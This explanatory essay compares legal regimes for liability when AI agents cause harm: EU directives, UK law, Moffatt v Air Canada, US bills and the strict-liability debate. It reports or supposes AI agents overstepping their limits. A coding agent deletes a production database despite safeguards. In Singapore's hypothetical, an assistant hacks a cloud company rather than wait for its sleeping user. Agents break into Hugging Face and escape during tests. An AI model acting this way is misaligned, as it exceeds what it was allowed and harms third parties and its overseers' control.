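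Another presumption seems written with AI in mind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make proof difficult. This presumption should matter more in Germany, where a judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact, than in Ireland, where civil claimants ordinarily need only show that a fact is more likely than not. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on national rules that are stricter or looser than its own.

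The company can rebut any of these presumptions but needs records to do so. That partly answers Chan's concern that developers might keep poor logs to avoid blame. Missing logs mostly hurt the victim under American negligence law, but under the directive they can leave the company unable to disprove a defect that looks likely. The directive also presumes an agent defective if it lacks logging required by law.

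If both companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, and the one that pays the neighbour can seek recourse against the other under national law. A small software company can ask the manufacturer that uses its component to give up this right by contract. The small company would then bear none of the loss unless the neighbour sued it directly. This protects new businesses but gives them less reason to take care.

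### Which losses the directive leaves out

Only human beings can be injured persons under the directive, and only three kinds of damage count. The first is death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The second is damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for work. The third is the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026), the directive also drops the old rule that victims bear the first €500 of property damage themselves.

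These limits exclude much of what AI agents do wrong. IMDA mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. The company would have no claim under the directive, but a family might have one if an agent deleted its photos.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A burst pipe ruins the neighbour's furniture | Yes | It is private property |
| An agent deletes a family's photos | Yes, for costs such as recovering them | The data are private |
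| A coding agent deletes a company's database | No | The victim is a company and the data are professional |
| Screening software rejects an applicant because of race | No | Discrimination alone does not count |
| An agent removes a gym customer from a waiting list | No | Nobody suffered an injury or damage to property or data |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No | The victim is a company |
| A bookkeeping agent sends a client's money to the wrong account | No | The loss is purely financial |

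If the bookkeeping client is a business, its claim under the directive fails because it is not a human being and has lost only money. A private individual's claim would also fail if the loss were only money. The directive forbids companies to limit their liability by contract, but that doesn't help with a loss it doesn't cover. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not prevent this.

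The client would have to rely on national law. Its best claim would again be under its contract with the bookkeeping firm. The outcome of a tort claim against the model developer would depend on the country. In Germany the claim would probably fail, because the main provision on negligence protects life, health, property and similar rights but not money as such. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to pay for it, with no general exclusion for financial loss. A French court could therefore order the developer to compensate the client if the client proved that the developer was at fault and that the fault caused the wrong payment.

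### Countries that missed the deadline

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no visible progress.

Germany was among the most advanced of the twelve. Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that the new rules would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria was further behind, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December that its government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

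A victim generally cannot sue a private company under a directive that the country has not yet put into national law. An Austrian court would have to apply the old Austrian statute, reading it as closely to the directive as its wording allows. If that failed, the victim might sue Austria, and taxpayers would pay for a defect in a company's software if the suit succeeded. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Francovich* (1991) that a state must compensate people who lose out because it failed to carry out a directive. In that case, Italy had not set up a fund to cover unpaid wages at bankrupt companies.

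### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made existing national claims against developers, deployers or users easier to prove, without creating a new right to compensation.

The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of information about AI systems classed as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. If a victim proved that the defendant was at fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output, provided this was reasonably likely. For systems not classed as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

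In the bookkeeping case, a French client who proved that the developer had carelessly skipped a standard security test might not have had to prove that the test would have prevented the wrong payment. A German client would have gained little against the developer, because German law would still not have protected the money. A bookkeeping agent is probably not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied to either client.

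In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and it formally did so on 6 October, according to the EESC's *Artificial intelligence liability directive*. Fault claims over AI therefore remain a matter for national tort law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because no agreement was in sight. Commissioner Jozef Síkela repeated this in October 2026, blaming "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments vote (Soares 2026, in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make companies more competitive.

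Parliament was divided too. Three political groups on its consumer protection committee rejected the proposal in an opinion of 24 February 2025, while Axel Voss, a conservative member, warned of a "Wild West" (Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). In December 2025, the Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

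Some supporters of EU-wide rules thought the proposal was poor. A study for Parliament called for strict liability and described the original text as worse than no law, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that another study recommended a regulation covering all software.

The incidents of summer 2026 revived the argument over AI liability rules. In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for new rules, and Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act is not a good substitute for liability rules because its fines do not compensate victims, as the Socialist Brando Benifei told Soares's publication.

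Reviving the old proposal would fill only part of the gap, because each country would still decide whether lost money counts as damage. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a larger change, a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. The product directive applies to products that companies have placed on the market or put into service, so it may not cover an experimental model that escapes during a laboratory test, even if the model injures someone.

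### Self-driving cars in the United Kingdom

British law on self-driving cars separates compensation from blame more clearly than the EU's rules do. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. That person must still take over when the car issues a proper request to do so, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A government-approved company is responsible to regulators for how the car drives itself and can be fined.

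An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who need not prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This resembles Germany's treatment of officials, except that an insurer takes the place of the state and has a commercial reason to recover what it paid.

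Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a similar approach for AI agents, sorting them into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest two levels, and developers would bear more as the user's control shrinks.

The principle is sensible, but it suits cars better than AI agents. A car is either driving itself or not, and its passenger cannot redesign the controls, whereas the bookkeeping firm decides how much freedom its agent has. If removing an approval step moved the agent up a level and shifted liability to the developer, the firm would have an incentive to remove a useful precaution. The rule would have to distinguish autonomy the developer built in from autonomy the deployer chose.

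The British scheme also relies on existing compulsory motor insurance and has had little practical testing. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused Moffatt's request.

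In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for inaccurate information its chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

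The decision, which involved a tiny sum and binds no other court, shows how a victim can recover purely financial loss from a deployer. Moffatt was a customer who had reasonably relied on the airline's information. The bookkeeping client has a similar relationship with the firm, so the case supports a claim against the firm but not against the model developer. The tribunal also relied on negligence, so an airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully might have won.

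German courts are deciding who is responsible for what chatbots say and, since a June 2026 ruling on Google, for what AI search summaries say. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how a campaign group was funded. The court treated the chatbot's post as the company's own statement. Such an order prevents repetition but does not settle whether the company must pay compensation for harm already done.

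### Singapore's example

Singapore has no general product liability law that covers AI, so IMDA's group mostly considered contract and negligence. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, but Singapore's highest court held that they were binding. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That approach is hard to apply to an AI agent, because its programmer may never have considered the choice the agent made.

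The group then worked through an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y and tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive. One night it has to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight, but the file with her details is stored with Z, a cloud company whose servers are down for maintenance. The agent writes in its reasoning that it should consult Alice, but that she is asleep and the class may soon be full. It hacks into Z, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files. Thieves use the leaked data to steal from some of those customers.

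The victims' negligence claims could fail at several points. Company Y may owe no duty of care to strangers such as Z. The browser tool worked as intended, so its supplier was probably not careless, and Alice had taken a sensible precaution. The model developer and Y might be at fault if they had tested the agent badly or left out safeguards, but it would be hard to prove that this caused the hack. A court might also find that hacking was too remote from booking a class to be foreseeable. The group concluded that everyone in the chain might have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims would bear their own losses.

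The paper appeared in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face weakened the argument about foreseeability. The problem of proof remains.

Under strict liability, Z and its customers would not have to prove carelessness, but some members of the group worried that companies would face open-ended losses. Possible compromises included capping damages, applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or consumer products, and limiting how many steps removed from the agent a victim can be. A one-step limit might allow compensation for Z but not for the customers whose money the thieves stole.

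The EU's product directive, the strictest of its liability rules for AI, would not compensate Z, because it is a company, or Z's customers, because they lost money through a data leak. All of them would have to rely on national law and data protection claims.

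## Should a model developer pay even when it took reasonable care?

In Singapore's hypothetical case, everyone might have taken reasonable care, which would leave the victims to bear their own losses. Strict liability would make a company bear them instead, and under most proposals that company would be the model developer. A careless developer is already liable in principle for many kinds of harm. Strict liability would also make the developer pay for accidents it failed to prevent despite taking care, and for those where it was careless but the victim cannot prove it.

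### The case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting or keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does either must pay if it injures a neighbour, however careful they were. American courts call such activities abnormally dangerous. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity must create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil thinks developing advanced AI clearly meets the second condition, because training the models takes enormous computing power, but he expects argument over the first.

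Courts may also resist the comparison because, as Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* points out, they usually apply this rule to whoever carries out the dangerous activity, not to the seller of a dangerous thing. For example, a blaster is liable for the damage from an explosion, but the company that made the dynamite generally isn't. OpenAI acted like the blaster when it ran its own agents in a hacking test, whereas a developer that sells access to a model is closer to the dynamite maker. The existing rule therefore supports a claim by Hugging Face much better than one by the bookkeeping client, although a legislature could extend it to both.

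Weil also argues that negligence law fails when nobody knows how to prevent an accident. A plaintiff claiming negligence normally identifies something the defendant should have done. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil wrote that if a model behaves in a way that current science can neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British judge said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. American courts have held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. A developer that released a model despite a large, unexplained danger could hardly defend itself by saying it didn't know how to remove the danger.

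But the cricket club won that case. A ball had flown out of the ground and hit Bessie Stone on a nearby road, and the judges held that a reasonable club could ignore such a small risk. Ramakrishnan's answer helps the victims of reckless releases, but not someone injured by a small risk that was worth taking. Strict liability would compensate that person.

**Proving fault.** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has drafted a strict liability bill for legislators to adopt. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices.

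Even with the documents, a victim has to prove that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose the developer of the bookkeeping firm's model tested it for three weeks, and a careful company would have tested it for six. The client must show that the extra weeks would probably have revealed the weakness, and that the developer would then have fixed it or delayed the release. Weil thinks this will be difficult because AI models are opaque.

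Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, because American courts have often relaxed the rules on causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital had told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her family could not rule out that a normal dose would have had the same effect. Judge Guido Calabresi, who had developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of harm more likely, and that harm then happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. On that reasoning, the missing three weeks of tests might be enough to establish causation.

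Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if the model had clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken care. This would also help victims who cannot find an expert witness, because many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers and their organisations depend on those developers for access to models.

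These changes would bring negligence much closer to strict liability, but the developer could still win by proving that it had been careful. They would also help only if the law covered the loss. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a new duty of care for some financial and emotional harm, where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. This duty would cover a sales agent that defrauded a customer, but probably not one that made a mistake about a bank account, unless courts also adopted Ramakrishnan's alternative test, which depends on what people can clearly expect of a safe model.

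A developer controls its model's design, but negligence law only requires it to take the precautions a court would expect. Strict liability also rewards it for discovering better ones. Suppose a $5 million research project would reduce the harm from a developer's models by $8 million a year. A strictly liable developer would pay for the project. Under negligence, a developer that already met the legal standard would owe no damages, so the project would save it nothing. This seems to be one of the better arguments for strict liability, because many methods for making AI agents safe have yet to be invented.

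In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil also proposes a way to handle disasters so large that no company could pay for them. People could sue over smaller accidents that came close to a catastrophe, and the developer would pay punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken.

Suppose a developer releases a model with a flaw that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer would never pay for it, because after such a disaster the developer would be bankrupt or there might be no courts. The same flaw also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 million accident. To make the developer bear the $10 million of expected harm through the smaller accident, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages if that accident happened.

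The logic is sound, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. The award in this example would be 100 times the actual loss, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the loss will rarely be constitutional. The method also fails if the worst disasters happen without smaller accidents first.

### The case for requiring fault

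Strict liability looks much less attractive when a person deliberately misuses a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner can break into a cryptocurrency wallet and rob it, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread more malware. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay in both cases, though few people would want it to pay merely because its product was useful to a criminal.

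Strict liability could also make models less helpful to people who don't misuse them. Suppose a model answers a million questions a year about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer is worth $1 to the person who asks and earns the developer 5 cents. A few people misuse the information, causing $200,000 of expected harm. Society gains $800,000 overall, but a strictly liable developer would earn $50,000 and pay $200,000, so it would probably have the model refuse to answer. Under negligence, the developer could let the model keep answering without being liable for the harm, as long as doing so was reasonable.

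Weil responds by proposing to subsidize AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change whether a developer lets its model answer a particular question. In the medicine example, a developer that received a $1 million grant would still be $150,000 better off if its model refused. The grant would have to depend on the answers themselves, and no government could easily work out which of a model's many uses deserved one.

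A legislature could limit strict liability to dangerous abilities, such as designing new germs. But the ability to find weaknesses in software helps both attackers and the people who repair the software. To decide whether that ability is dangerous enough for strict liability, a court would have to weigh its risks against its benefits, much as courts do under negligence.

### Open models and small firms

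A developer that publishes its model for anyone to run loses control over what others do with it. They can remove its safeguards or retrain it for another purpose. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases. The university should pay for a wrong diagnosis, but it is hard to see why the original developer should, unless it had reason to expect such carelessness.

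The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving their published models, including versions modified by others, for five years after release. This liability would give developers a reason to consider misuse before publication, when they can still act to prevent it. But it might also stop them from publishing models that researchers use to study AI safety and that defenders use to find weaknesses in their own systems. The bill could therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on what the model can do and whether attackers already have something similar.

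Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argued in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that judges and state officials lack the expertise to set rules for AI. Small developers may also lack the staff that large ones have to follow dozens of different state laws. Frazier favoured a federal moratorium on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

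Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that the moratorium could have left a regulatory vacuum. A strict liability rule can also exempt small companies, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does by covering only the developers of the most powerful models. Frazier's objection is a stronger argument against differing state laws than against strict liability itself.

### Dean Ball's objections

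Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, is sceptical of relying on lawsuits. But in *How Should AI Liability Work?*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he grants that supporters of liability "have a point". They hope liability will make companies compete to be safer, and he accepts that advanced AI may well be more dangerous than ordinary software.

Ball's doubts are mainly about who would write the rules. In a lawsuit, judges and jurors without technical training decide what a developer should have done, one accident at a time and often years later. Their verdicts may conflict, and a verdict in one state can affect a product sold in every state. In 2025 he proposed that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from claims over their customers' misuse.

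The worry about untrained jurors is a stronger argument against negligence than against strict liability. Under strict liability, jurors don't have to decide how many weeks of testing were enough. They still have to decide what caused the harm and how much to award, so costs would remain hard to predict. But the company would know that it had to pay for the accidents its model caused.

Ramakrishnan and Weil are also closer than their labels suggest. Ramakrishnan rejects strict liability for misuse and for dangerous abilities in general, but is open to a narrow version for egregious malfunctions, because these usually indicate carelessness anyway. Treating a model's own misbehaviour differently from a person's misuse seems more useful than applying a single rule to all AI harm. A developer has a strong claim to leniency when a criminal used its model as a tool, but a much weaker one when the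 agent broke into a stranger's computer without being asked to.

### What the bills would change

Five American proposals take different positions on these questions.

**Rhode Island's S0358** would make a developer liable when its AI injured someone who wasn't using it, if the same act by a human would have been negligent or intentionally wrongful. According to AI Frontiers, the developer might have to pay even if it had taken considerable care. This resembles German state liability, except that the court would consider whether an imaginary human, instead of an official, had done wrong.

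The bill would also presume that the AI had any state of mind the claim required, unless the developer showed otherwise. That would help a victim like Hugging Face, whose hacking claim against OpenAI may fail because no human intended the break-in. In the bookkeeping case, the client could argue that a human who sent money to an unchecked account would have been negligent. But human conduct is an awkward standard for software, because an agent might make far fewer mistakes than people do and still make a few that no person would. It might also miss a pattern across a million invoices that a computer should notice, even though no human could.

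The *AI LEAD Act*, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, combines the two standards. It would make a developer liable for careless design or inadequate warnings. It would also make the developer strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer had taken "all possible care".

The strict part may be less strict than it sounds, because the bill does not define what makes an AI system's condition defective. For claims of careless design, the victim must normally show that a reasonable alternative existed. If courts extended that requirement to the strict claims, victims would again need evidence about training that only the developer has. However, the bill defines a product's design to include unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not argue that a surprising action was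 not part of the design.

The AI LEAD Act would remove the main obstacle to the bookkeeping client's claim against the developer, because the bill covers financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm. But it gives individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers the right to sue. A client that is a company might have to persuade an attorney general to act, although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

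**The Future of Life Institute's model bill** is the strictest of the five but applies to the fewest accidents. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, but the harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The bill would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

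Under this definition, a thousand small accidents in a year could together count as a catastrophe, which suits a technology that repeats its errors. But if a model misdirected 5,000 payments in a year, the average loss would have to be $200,000 to reach the $1 billion threshold, and lost money may not count as property damage. The threshold for deaths is also arbitrary, since victims' families would have to prove fault if an AI system killed 99 people but not if it killed 100. This probably wouldn't distort safety decisions much, because developers can't plan for an accident to stay just below the threshold. The computing threshold is a bigger weakness, since better training methods can make a model dangerous with less computing power.

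Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act in response to the hacking incidents of 2026. It would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

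When Hawley announced the plan, he described liability for reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk one knows about, so it is harder to prove than negligence. The plan would still help Hugging Face, because recklessness is easier to prove than the intent that current hacking law requires. But it would reward a company for not knowing what its agents were doing, which is a poor incentive when those agents might escape during a test.

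The CLAIM Act is a draft that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in October 2026. It would clarify developers' liability for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

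| Proposal | What triggers liability | Standard | Developers covered | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island S0358 | An AI injures a non-user through an act that would be a wrong if a human did it | Close to strict, since the developer's own care may not protect it | Developers of models the bill covers | In a state Senate committee in June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | An AI system causes physical, financial, reputational or emotional harm | Negligence for design and warnings, strict liability for dangerous defects | Developers of any size | Introduced in the US Senate in 2025 |
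| Future of Life Institute's model bill | A catastrophe above a fixed threshold | Strict, with no need to prove a defect | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Published as a model in July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | An agent hacks a computer system | Recklessness, as Hawley described the plan | Developers, and also operators | Introduced in the US Senate by 1 October 2026 |
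| CLAIM Act | A developer's agent harms someone | Would make third-party claims easier | AI developers | Draft released on 7 October 2026 |

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration has mostly relied on existing law and voluntary promises. Its June order on AI hacking directed prosecutors to use existing statutes. On 29 September, Trump met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". The document calls for companies to use layers of controls and audits, but an injured person cannot enforce a moral commitment in court. Lawsuits under general law therefore remain the main way to make a developer pay.

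This approach has some merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators the next day that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new technology. Several Republicans at the hearing also feared that new rules would help China overtake the United States. But Ohm warned that hacking laws written for humans may fail because they require intent, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. The Democratic senator Andy Kim doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough.

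Relying on lawsuits makes sense only if victims can win them. Under current law, Hugging Face and the bookkeeping client might both lose a suit against a careless developer because the harm they suffered was financial. An administration that prefers lawsuits to regulation therefore has a good reason to support a liability bill.

Senators were also negotiating a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill's effect on victims would depend on whether they could sue for a breach of the new duty. If only the government could enforce that duty, and the bill also overrode state liability laws, injured people could have fewer claims than before.

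### Why liability can discourage safety research

Ramakrishnan's most serious doubt is that every kind of liability can discourage developers from investigating their models' dangers, because what they learn can help a victim prove causation and persuade a jury to award punitive damages. Companies that sell chemicals and other dangerous products have long had the same reason not to test them. But regulators often require those companies to test and report, while the rules for AI developers require much less.

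Under strict liability, a company would lose less by revealing that it was careless, because it would have to pay anyway. But Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could give companies more reason to make it hard to find proof that the model caused the harm, since a victim would need to prove little else.

Suppose a developer can either run a model on its own servers, where it keeps logs, or publish it for anyone to copy. A cyberattack using the model would cost its victims $500 million.

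| | Developer's own servers | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 2% | 4% |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $20 million |
| Chance that victims can trace the attack to the model | 90% | 20% |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $9 million | $4 million |
| Expected damages under negligence, if only publishing is careless | Nothing | $4 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would save $5 million by publishing the model, even though that is twice as dangerous as keeping it on its own servers. Under negligence, keeping it on its own servers would cost the developer less, provided courts recognized that publishing it was careless. The figures are invented, but they show why a stricter rule does not always lead to safer decisions. The Future of Life Institute's five-year rule wouldn't solve this, because victims would still have to trace the attack.

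Lawsuits can also reveal information, because a victim who has to prove negligence has a reason to look for internal documents. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. A victim who did not need to prove fault would have less reason to look for such evidence, although the prospect of punitive damages might be reason enough.

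The argument is mostly theoretical, and AI companies do not always behave as it predicts. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models that two of the victims had not noticed, even though doing so exposed it to claims. Reputation, conscience and fear of a later leak can all lead a company to disclose harm. Depending on these motives would still be unwise, particularly for dangers that only the developer can discover.

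Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot replace regulation. Ramakrishnan had argued in The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. Such abilities were emerging by 2026.

### Reports, court orders and audits

One reply is to keep liability and require disclosure. California already requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. A draft national law, the Great American AI Act, would require such companies to publish safety plans and follow them, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and accept outside audits, and would bar them from punishing whistleblowers, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

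A duty to report helps only if hiding an incident costs the developer more than reporting it. Suppose a developer would owe $20 million in damages if it reported an incident, and a hidden incident has a one-in-five chance of being discovered. Hiding it would then cost an average of $4 million in damages, which is $16 million less than reporting it. Because the developer would pay a penalty for concealment only one time in five, that penalty would have to exceed $80 million to make up the difference. California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Protecting whistleblowers could do more than modestly raising that cap. If it raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough.

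Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk of reporting incidents candidly. When an American plane crashes, victims cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence in a claim for damages, though they can prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI incident reports would let developers share what they had learned without claimants using the reports as evidence against them. The rule should not cover the underlying logs, because a company could then hide evidence by putting it in a report.

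Court-ordered disclosure is a weaker answer to Ramakrishnan. It can uncover a warning that managers ignored, but not the result of a test that nobody ran. It also comes after someone has been hurt and has found a reason to sue, and a settlement can keep the documents private. The EU presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence, which discourages concealment once a case has begun but does little to make a developer look for new dangers before then.

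Audits address the incentive to stay ignorant more directly, because an outsider can insist on a test before release. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make developers pay extra damages for harm if they hadn't hired independent auditors, or if they failed to discover and disclose the incident. Ramakrishnan also suggests penalizing a developer after a catastrophe if a rival was using a safety measure that might have prevented it. That would encourage companies to copy each other's best practices, but it might also make them reluctant to share a new precaution that could become the standard for everyone. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant.

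### Safe harbours and their likeness to immunity

A **safe harbour** rewards a company that meets certain conditions, such as passing an audit, by protecting it from some or all liability. California's SB 813, a bill proposed in 2025, would have shielded AI developers that complied with standards set by outside bodies. Ball's certification plan is similar. Under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, a court could consider a developer's compliance with safety rules but still hold it liable.

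A safe harbour is attractive because a developer would no longer have to choose between learning about a danger and limiting its liability. It would have to let auditors look for dangers, and would be safer from lawsuits if it did. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research on how to combine different approaches to liability for AI agents, and a safe harbour is one way to combine liability with regulation.

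But a safe harbour is a form of immunity, and victims bear the losses. Qualified immunity protects an American police officer when no earlier case had clearly established that the conduct was unlawful. A safe harbour could protect a developer when no auditor had thought to test for the danger. In both cases, the first people to suffer a new kind of harm would go without compensation. AI agents are likely to cause new kinds of harm more often than police officers do.

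Full protection would also weaken the incentive to do better than the standard. Suppose the auditors require the $40,000 of training from the bookkeeping example, and researchers then discover a $30,000 test that would prevent another $60,000 of expected harm. A developer that still had to compensate victims would run the test immediately, but one with full protection would have no financial reason to run it until the auditors required it.

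German law suggests a better bargain, because it protects the official and still compensates the victim. An audited developer could also be protected from punitive damages but still be liable for the victim's actual loss. Developers with the most to fear from a hostile jury would still have a strong reason to accept an audit. Some might find this reward too small, in which case legislators could also cap damages and have a public fund or an insurer cover losses above the cap.

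Protecting audited developers from liability would work only if the auditors were rigorous. Immunity apparently did little harm in American military hospitals, where doctors had to answer to professional standards and to their superiors. AI auditing has no comparable tradition, and Frazier warned of a shortage of qualified auditors and of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without becoming safer. If developers could choose and pay their own auditors, the most lenient auditors would attract the most business. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, and withdraw protection from any developer that hid an incident from them.

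## When should the deployer or the user answer for what an agent does?

An auditor can test a model before release but cannot know what thousands of businesses will later let it do. In the bookkeeping example, the firm let its agent pay new accounts without approval, and no test of the model would have revealed that choice. Making the developer liable therefore addresses only part of the problem. The law already holds employers liable for work they give employees, and several legal scholars want to adapt this vicarious liability to AI agents.

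### How an employer's liability works

Suppose a delivery driver hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian must first show that the driver was negligent. The court then asks whether the driver was an employee or an independent contractor. The driver is an employee if the company controls how the work is done, and a contractor if the company only orders a result. A company usually owes nothing for a contractor's carelessness. If the driver was an employee acting within the scope of employment, the company pays, even if it chose and trained the driver well.

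Employers can usually pay when employees can't, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to supervise. Judges have also reasoned that it is fair for a business that profits from an activity to pay for the accidents that typically come with it.

An employer can be liable for harm an employee causes while disobeying orders. A London bus company had forbidden its drivers to race or obstruct rival buses, but one of them pulled in front of a rival and overturned it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had to pay because the driver had been doing his job, though in a forbidden way. But an employer is not liable when the employee is on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". A driver who makes a short detour to buy lunch is usually still at work, while one who borrows the van for a weekend trip is not.

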